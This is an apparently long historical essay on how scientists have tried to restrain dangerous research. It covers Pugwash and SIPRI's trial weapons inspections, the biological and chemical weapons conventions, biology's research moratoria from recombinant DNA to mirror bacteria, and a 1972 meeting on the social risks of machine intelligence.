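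The biologists developed their alternative on a beach in Dubrovnik during the 1963 conference. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had spent that summer studying biological weapons at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had also visited the arms inspectors of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, who checked production records and research trends in its members' laboratories. Meselson, Kaplan and several others proposed trying similar checks in a few countries from both blocs and the neutral states. A year later, Pugwash set up the Biological Warfare Study Group, which took on the project, starting with laboratories in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague.

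Pugwash had little money for research. The Swedish parliament was then founding the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Pugwash advised on its design. When SIPRI opened in 1966, it took over the inspection project, along with many of the people involved. The study group stopped meeting under its own name after 1969.

SIPRI's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1975) describes a larger experiment in 1968 and 1969, in which SIPRI invited 22 non-secret laboratories and factories in nine European countries to accept inspectors. Fourteen agreed. Each filled in a questionnaire about its buildings, equipment, staff, vaccinations and microbes. Then inspectors, usually two scientists and a secretary, spent a day or two interviewing managers and touring the site. They looked for signs that the site could secretly produce ten kilograms of bacterial paste or spores,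 enough to attack a few square kilometres. An experienced inspector needed to see only a few critical things, so companies didn't have to reveal their whole production process.

Nobody tested whether the inspectors could detect secret production. Secretly converting one of the laboratories for a test would have cost about $100,000, and SIPRI spent only about $11,000 on the entire project. Instead, SIPRI asked 77 scientists to estimate the chance that an unannounced sixth visit would expose secret production at a hypothetical laboratory that the same team had already inspected five times. The 51 who gave a figure put it at about one in two on average. Those who had not taken part in the visits gave answers about 20 per cent lower.

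Even that estimate assumed conditions that the experiment had not met. The laboratories knew the date and the inspectors' names weeks in advance. SIPRI admitted choosing "rather easy cases" where it had personal contacts, and it left out the United States and the Soviet Union. But it later calculated that a medium-sized country with a serious biological arsenal would need enough material for about a hundred attacks, which would be much harder to hide than ten kilograms. SIPRI concluded that substantial verification was possible if inspectors had good records, free access and the right to arrive at short notice. Visits to friendly laboratories could not show whether governments would ever grant those conditions.

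### Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention

By early 1971 the governments negotiating the biological convention were deciding to leave out any serious verification, so the trial inspections had little effect on its text. Pugwash's claim to have influenced the treaty depends mostly on personal contacts, especially Meselson's with Henry Kissinger.

In May 1967, a month before the Paris meeting that led to the contact with Hanoi, Kissinger attended a Pugwash workshop on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, where the biological study group was also meeting. Perry Robinson says that Meselson, who knew Kissinger from Harvard, first exposed him there to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons. By 1969 Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November and added toxins, the poisons that living things produce,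 in February 1970. Perry Robinson considers Kissinger the main influence on that decision.

Nixon had other reasons to end the offensive biological weapons programme. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had provoked protests, and Congress was holding hearings. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the policy review that preceded the decision and wanted to end the programme. Meselson helped persuade the administration by giving Kissinger good arguments at the right moment, but it did not have to give up very much.

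Pugwash's influence on the British side is harder to judge. In July 1968 the minister responsible for disarmament, Fred Mulley, told the cabinet that progress on chemical weapons was difficult while the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Britain therefore proposed dealing with biological weapons first. According to Perry Robinson, ministers in contact with SIPRI had heard about its trial inspections and been encouraged to support the plan. But SIPRI later publicly opposed separating the two because it feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would seem to condone chemical ones.

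Nixon's decision changed what American scientists worked on. The army destroyed its biological weapons, and the government turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, into a cancer research centre. The convention that followed prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but gives inspectors no right to look for them. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. The American and Soviet text dropped both, according to testimony by Milton Leitenberg, a former member of SIPRI's team, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

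### The Soviet programme after the ban

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg testified that a small group of senior figures in the Academy of Sciences was instrumental in keeping the programme going. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was a prominent advocate who saw military uses for new genetic engineering methods.

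The programme used five military sites and nearly 50 research institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The institutes and plants worked under the cover of the Academy, the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

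The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most serious evidence against Pugwash's record on biological weapons. The programme's leading scientific supporters belonged to the same Academy that oversaw Soviet participation in Pugwash. The biological study group had no Soviet scientist on its steering committee, and SIPRI's inspectors never visited a Soviet laboratory. In October 1976, when the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a year, Pugwash (1976) listed the convention among the organisation's positive contributions to disarmament. Western intelligence agencies also failed to grasp the scale of the violation, so it would be unfair to expect a few visiting professors to have found it. But friendly contact between scientists could not replace inspections.

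In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Meselson judged that explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s. When he was finally able to take a team to the city in 1992, they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, from which the anthrax had escaped.

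Scepticism served Meselson better in the dispute over "yellow rain". In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins. Pugwash (1982) reported that most participants at a workshop thought the published evidence far too weak. Meselson and his colleagues later identified the yellow spots as the droppings of wild bees. He called the indications of an attack illusory in *The challenge of biological and chemical weapons*, an editorial for the World Health Organization. The two cases differed mostly in access to evidence. Independent scientists could examine the yellow spots under a microscope, but for thirteen years they could not investigate freely in Sverdlovsk.

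*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the US government fed Moscow false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. The deception may have encouraged Moscow's own programme by strengthening an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Without inspections, Soviet leaders had no reliable way to check. American scientists had stopped work on biological weapons while Soviet scientists greatly increased theirs, so biological weapons research worldwide may well have grown after the ban.

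### Chemical plants and the 1993 convention

Pugwash returned to chemical weapons in 1974, when the Finnish Pugwash group hosted the first workshop of a new study group, this time with a Soviet chemist, Oleg Reutov, on the steering committee. Over the next eighteen years the study group held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. Serious multilateral negotiations on a treaty did not start until 1984, so for its first decade the study group worked on methods that diplomats might later need.

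All nerve gases of military importance contain phosphorus, so the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City proposed using records to track how much phosphorus entered a country's chemical industry and how much came out in legitimate products. A large unexplained gap would call for an inspection. Finnish and Dutch laboratories compared their techniques for finding traces of chemical weapons in dirty, diluted samples, and the Finns developed this work into standard handbooks that became known as the Blue Books.

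The group also ran trial inspections of factories in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Bayer and Shell had cooperated with this work from its early years under SIPRI. While planning the visits, company managers learned what a treaty would require of them, and the scientists learned which information a company most needed to protect. About a decade after the first visit, governments began running their own trial inspections.

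A study of thiodiglycol had a more direct effect. Textile companies use this chemical as a solvent, but Iraq was buying it to make mustard gas. In 1990 the group and SIPRI began studying who normally made and used it worldwide, to find out what kind of monitoring could detect its diversion to weapons. Perry Robinson says the results influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

By 1992 members of the national negotiating teams outnumbered everyone else at the workshops. Critics in Pugwash disliked this closeness to governments, and Perry Robinson writes that some Japanese members regarded it as "supping with the devil". The negotiators' presence makes it likely that the group's ideas reached the people drafting the treaty, but it also makes it hard to tell which ideas the negotiators took from the workshops and which they brought.

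Political events explain much of the treaty's timing. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s made the danger obvious, and in 1987 the Soviet government accepted intrusive inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush gave up the American demand to keep some chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them. Australia then produced a compromise draft that helped finish the negotiations. None of this depended on Pugwash, and governments might have reached a treaty without it. Pugwash has a stronger claim to have helped bring the chemical industry into the talks. Perry Robinson thinks companies might have joined anyway, but probably more slowly and with more conflict. Pugwash was inspecting plants long before the official negotiators were, which supports his view.

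### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to define a chemical weapon without banning chemicals that industry needs. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, but manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics. If the treaty had simply listed banned chemicals, including phosgene would have badly damaged the plastics industry, and omitting it would have let armies legally put it in shells.

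The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by banning purposes. It treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless two conditions hold:

1. Its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement.
2. The type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

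Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The biological convention similarly prohibits microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 contains the same test, so the test binds individuals there as well as the government.

The rule suits dual-use science because it lets most chemists continue legitimate work on dangerous substances. It also covers weapons not yet invented. Soviet chemists had secretly developed the Novichok family of nerve agents, which the treaty's lists did not include. Member states added them only in 2019, after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury, but making them as weapons was already illegal.

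The drawback is that inspectors cannot measure intention as they can a quantity, so the treaty relies on lists for routine inspections. Its three schedules of chemicals determine much of what companies must declare and how often inspectors visit, so the ban covers far more than the inspectors check. According to Pugwash (2008), inspectors were adequately covering plants that handled listed chemicals, but not the many other chemical producers, some of which could switch to making weapons.

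The treaty's permitted purposes can also leave room for abuse. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful anaesthetics, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the treaty allows. The member states did not decide until 2021 that police may not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

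### What changed for chemists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague began enforcing the treaty in April 1997. Member states must pass criminal laws against chemical weapons, declare relevant factories and admit inspectors. Pugwash's *Geneva meeting on Strengthening the BWC* (1997) reported 66 inspections in the first few months, although about a third of member states had not yet sent in their declarations. By 1999, according to Meselson, inspectors had made about 350 inspections, including visits to 34 storage sites with some eight million munitions.

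Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies that make listed chemicals file annual paperwork and occasionally receive foreign inspectors. Most university chemists notice very little effect. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for medical or research purposes without OPCW inspection, although national laws may be stricter. The treaty affected weapons chemists most, because their employers had to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy those they had. Pugwash (2025) counts 193 member states and notes that they had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023. That does not cover any undeclared weapons, and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the treaty in 2013.

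The biological convention still has no inspection system like the one for chemical weapons. Governments spent years negotiating one before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that an effective biological treaty would probably need similar declarations, visits and inspections, but think rapid progress is unlikely. Member states met again in Geneva in August 2026 to discuss strengthening the convention. Pugwash is still involved, and The Trench's *Challenges to the BTWC and CWC* reports that 75 people attended the first online event of Pugwash's current working group in October 2025.

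Professional bodies moved more slowly than governments. Leiv Sydnes (2025), in *IUPAC and OPCW*, describes how the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which he once led, went "from reluctant support to active collaboration" with the OPCW. In 2015 the OPCW brought together chemists from more than twenty countries to write the Hague Ethical Guidelines. These say that chemistry should benefit people and the environment, and that chemists should report misuse and learn how others could misuse their work. Supervisors should make sure that nobody uses their chemicals or equipment for harmful purposes.

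The guidelines are voluntary and were written for universities, companies and chemical societies to draw on in their own codes. The American Chemical Society used them in 2016 when it organised a code of ethics for chemists worldwide. But there is no good evidence that they have changed what chemists do. No one monitors compliance, and the number of codes that borrow from the guidelines doesn't show whether any chemist has dropped a project or reported a suspicious order because of them. Any such effect would also be hard to separate from the effect of the treaty, which had already made it a crime in most countries to help build a chemical weapon by the time the guidelines appeared.

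## Research moratoria in biology, 1974 to 2026

Pugwash addressed most of its requests to governments. Biologists have several times asked their own colleagues to stop a kind of experiment, which is closer to what many proposals for computing recommend. They did this for recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu in 2012, gene-edited babies from 2015 and mirror-image bacteria in 2024.

### Recombinant DNA

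In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually spliced it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some biologists worried that an altered strain might infect people and spread.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off one of his own experiments, which used DNA from a monkey tumour virus, because colleagues objected. In April 1974, at the request of the US National Academy of Sciences, he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included James Watson and David Baltimore. Eleven biologists signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* printed in July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off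 two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the danger. *Trust in Science*, a later article on gene editing, describes the first kind as adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to plasmids, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

TIME's *DOOMSDAY* compared the appeal by Berg's group with Szilard's attempt in 1939 to keep fission results out of print. Berg's group went further than Szilard by asking colleagues not to do the experiments at all.

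The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of any known breach. It is plausible because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and its two main inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with a key plasmid and could ask them to promise not to misuse it. The moratorium lasted only seven months and did not cover most other gene splicing. Without it, some laboratories would almost certainly have done the banned experiments, since the field was growing fast and the experiments were scientifically attractive.

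The pause on experiments did not stop Stanford from applying for a patent on the basic methods of gene cloning in November 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how objections from Stanford's own biochemists forced Cohen and the university to defend the patent.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists (TIME counted 134), along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* credits the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, the two main US funders of basic biology, with supporting the work. The participants agreed to replace the halt with containment matched to the estimated risk, except for the most dangerous experiments, which would still have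 to wait. Laboratories would use physical barriers such as sealed cabinets and, for riskier work, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory as well.

The NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. It banned several classes of experiment, set four levels of physical containment for the rest, and required universities with NIH grants to set up biosafety committees. Most researchers complied, but in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although most said they did. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as researchers gained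 experience and found no sign of the feared harm. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Watson by then regretted supporting the moratorium, and he campaigned against any law to regulate the research.

The meeting's agenda was narrow. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained that year that the participants had not considered the wider social and ethical effects of genetic engineering, including its possible use on humans (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The organisers also left out biological weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention came into force only a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that the discussion would have been better with Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger on those weapons but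 was not there. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would exploit the same methods. Nothing agreed at Asilomar could have prevented that programme, which is the most serious case of substitution.

Berg defended the narrow agenda because the participants had only a few days to reach a decision. He was probably right that a wider one would have prevented agreement. But the question of who should decide remained unsettled, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it.

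### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over this death rate, which the virologist Peter Palese thought too high because mild cases go uncounted. The virus did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, and which mutations health officials should watch for. Both used NIH money to alter the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

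In September 2011 Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, to review both papers. In December the board unanimously recommended that neither appear in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives as the board's main reason that the danger of misuse outweighed the benefit to vaccines and wild-bird monitoring. Under its recommendation, the journals could print the findings without the details needed to repeat the work, and the government would give those details to scientists with a legitimate need. There was no precedent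 for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and promised not to experiment with live viruses that already did. They extended the pause several times. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* puts its length at more than eight months, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* shows that the researchers formally ended it in January 2013, after a year.

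The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March 2012 and reversed its advice against full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka and Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die. A World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication, and US officials had found no workable legal way to share the details with only some scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

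The board had asked for a specific change and did not get it. The researchers' own pause was just as specific, and there is no known breach of it, but it began after both teams had done the experiments that caused the alarm. It delayed the follow-up work by about a year. It's hard to credit that delay entirely to conscience, because the researchers chose when to stop and resume, and they faced the threat of stricter rules if they didn't stop.

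The US government then took over, suspending funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, in this case to spread or cause disease more effectively. The suspension lasted until December 2017, and in 2019 officials let Fouchier and Kawaoka resume under a new review process. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but President Trump ordered a replacement that month and the NIH paused 40 projects.

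The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy in July. It bars federal funding for experiments that could both make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and seriously harm society. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of these experiments, interprets the policy as a ban on work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

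Other scientists think the policy is too vague. About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter control, told its reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

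### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, lets biologists cut DNA at a chosen place and change it. If a doctor edits an embryo and implants it, the child can pass the change on to later generations. *Trust in Science* noted in 2017 that the discussion at first followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published appeal, then a large conference. Baltimore, who had been in Berg's group in 1974, chaired an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In early 2017, however, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions.

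He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in November 2018, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but his infection posed little risk to them, and doctors had established ways to prevent transmission to a child. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A third baby with edited genes was born the following year.

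He had raised his own funds, and Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. China had prohibited this use of edited embryos in 2003, but the rules carried weak penalties. Several American scientists knew of his plans. Some told him not to go ahead, but none made the plans public.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. He left prison in 2022. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a fixed-term global moratorium. Others who opposed He's experiment, including Baltimore, thought a moratorium too rigid and preferred to work out the conditions for editing embryos responsibly.

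Nearly everyone had followed the 2015 statement, but many would have held back anyway because the method was unsafe and dozens of countries already banned its use. The consensus failed because one determined scientist could act alone, and nobody could reverse the births. Few others seem to have taken up the work since then. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he is not known to have done it. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to study embryo editing with private money.

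### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes don't break them down easily. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, and estimates of how long it might take range from 10 to 30 years.

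In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They argued that immune systems might largely fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders announce they would not pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but asked for no new limits on individual mirror molecules. They argued that mirror bacteria would bring little benefit because there are other ways to make the useful molecules.

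*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), delivered to a National Academies workshop, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* that predicted mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. Even so, the National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders backed related projects, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

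The 2024 warning had more effect, probably because some of its signatories had wanted to make mirror organisms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells and now opposes making them, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. She says that virtually everyone in the small community interested in the idea has agreed not to proceed, according to a report carried in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Other signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror organisms had stopped. These are the campaigners' own accounts. Ireland confirms that projects have shrunk or ended, but doesn't establish how many did so because of the warning.

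In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They later published 27 joint statements, called entreaties, each of which needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Nearly a hundred people signed one against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, complains that the organisers turned away critics of biotechnology who applied to attend.

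Later meetings dealt more with how to govern the research. In Paris that June, many participants thought self-regulation would not be enough. Participants at a meeting in Washington in October discussed how governance, safety and public dialogue could develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should ever do such work, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The most recent large meeting took place in Singapore in late September 2026. Its hosts wrote in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that scientists still disagree about how far work toward a mirror bacterium should be allowed to go.

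A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, is the hardest case. It would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others fear that a broad moratorium would block useful medical research, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The risk is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but Ireland found the evidence on immune systems less clear. Researchers could test much of it without building anything dangerous.

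Funders have mostly accepted the narrower request. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating them, among other experiments. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In Singapore, a refusal by funders is still a proposal.

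As far as anyone knows, researchers made the specific change asked of them, and nobody has taken up the work they abandoned. But a laboratory gives up much less by dropping a goal that is at least a decade away than by cancelling next month's experiment, so the restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

### What the stronger cases share

Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria are the two cases where scientists stopped before what they feared had happened. In both, people who wanted to do the work helped call for it to stop, and few laboratories could ignore them. The flu researchers had the same standing in their field but acted only after the results had caused a scandal.

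Both halts also covered a small part of a larger field, so most colleagues could keep working. A narrow definition isn't enough, though. The 2015 statement dealt with implanting edited embryos, which is about as easy to define as any experiment in biology. It was weaker because it attached conditions, and nobody had the authority to judge whether a scientist had met them. Berg's group had instead set up a meeting where scientists would decide what could resume. The dispute over the 2026 policy illustrates how a definition broad enough to cover every dangerous experiment also covers tuberculosis research.

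The expected benefit probably matters more than the wording. Biosafety Now complains in *spineless again* that the 2025 Asilomar meeting agreed about mirror bacteria, still a distant prospect, but not about altered viruses already stored in freezers. Virologists have careers, grants and possible vaccines at stake in those viruses, whereas almost nobody needs a mirror bacterium. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson accuses Imperiale and Casadevall of the same inconsistency for rejecting mirror organisms after defending gain-of-function work. They can reply that mirror organisms could do far more harm and would bring less benefit.

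Biosafety committees have been better at making researchers follow rules than at stopping projects. They mainly ask whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely, and Kawaoka's university committee had approved his experiment. Funders have more power, because they can suspend grants without the researchers' agreement. The US suspension in 2014 lasted three times as long as the voluntary flu pause. Funders can also refuse to support work before it starts, as several now have with mirror life.

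Funders cannot enforce restrictions on researchers who can get money elsewhere. Genentech was outside the NIH guidelines in 1976, He Jiankui paid for his experiment with money he had raised himself, and the 2026 US policy leaves privately funded research to future legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US government list of concern.

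## Computing's first attempts: a meeting in 1972 and the review of cryptography papers

In June 1972, two years before Paul Berg's group asked biologists to put off some gene-splicing experiments, ten men spent five days at a villa on Lake Como discussing whether intelligent machines might threaten humanity. Nearly all of them worked on machine intelligence, which they treated as another name for artificial intelligence (AI). They listed the dangers but did not ask anyone to act on them. A few years later, the US government began pressing cryptographers to let it see their papers before publication.

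### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The meeting was the idea of Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker and former geneticist who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs its history from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted the group at its villa. In April 1971 Michie told the foundation that he wanted to discuss threats such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's confidence in their own intellect. He planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it took place, the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The new title shifted the focus from researchers' duties to the possible effects of their machines.

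To justify the grant, Michie sent the foundation a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and then left. Gregory argued that some of the most important questions were moral, so nobody could answer them by measuring outcomes. His main example was a machine acting as a judge. He also warned that inventions often do harm in ways nobody notices at first. Horse-drawn buses, for instance, had led builders to put poor housing in badly drained valleys, where people fell ill.

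Gregory did not attend, and Michie mostly invited friends and colleagues. The participants included John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his written outline of the discussions. Olson thought the group had badly needed anthropologists, political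 scientists and philosophers.

Green's outline lists the dangers that the group discussed:

- People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions.
- They might lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks running a city might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies might become tyrannical by using better methods of detecting, persuading and coercing people.
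- Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence.

He gave about as much space to benefits, including better education and help for artists and scientists. The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies".

To reduce the dangers, Bobrow suggested that governments control large collections of data so that megalomaniacs couldn't exploit them. But most of the proposals called for more research, such as work on programs that could understand other programs. At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion that computing was beginning to have important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. They did not recommend any limits on research or commit to further work on the subject.

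### Why the participants asked for nothing

McCarthy's explanation was that it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour also doubted that the time was right. Powell calls this disingenuous, since the participants had spent much of the week speculating. Michie had handed out a questionnaire at the start and again at the end, asking how soon machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk that they would eventually take over.

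Powell thinks the participants had two other reasons. One was faith in their research. McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so he thought the best way to deal with its risks was to keep developing it. The other, mainly for Michie, was money. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was reviewing British AI research for the government. He was especially critical of Michie's work and wanted funders to support biomedical and industrial applications instead of robots. Michie knew before the meeting that his funding was at risk. His early plans had dealt only with threats, but the group's final terms of reference also included benefits.

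The evidence about money is circumstantial. The dates fit, but Powell cites no letter in which Michie says he changed the agenda to protect his grants, and claims only that Lighthill's review might have influenced him. The participants' own explanation also deserves more credit than she gives it. People can consistently list possible harms and still think that nobody knows enough to act on them. Powell herself notes that researchers later largely abandoned the group's methods, and that the harms it predicted came from neural networks, which it had not considered. A ban on particular techniques in 1972 would therefore probably have covered the wrong ones.

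Still, the group could have set up a permanent committee or proposed rules for the large databases that already worried Bobrow, neither of which depended on knowing the right technique. The scientists who opposed mirror bacteria did so before anyone could build them. But they were giving up only a small part of their field, whereas human-level machine intelligence was the main ambition of several people at the villa.

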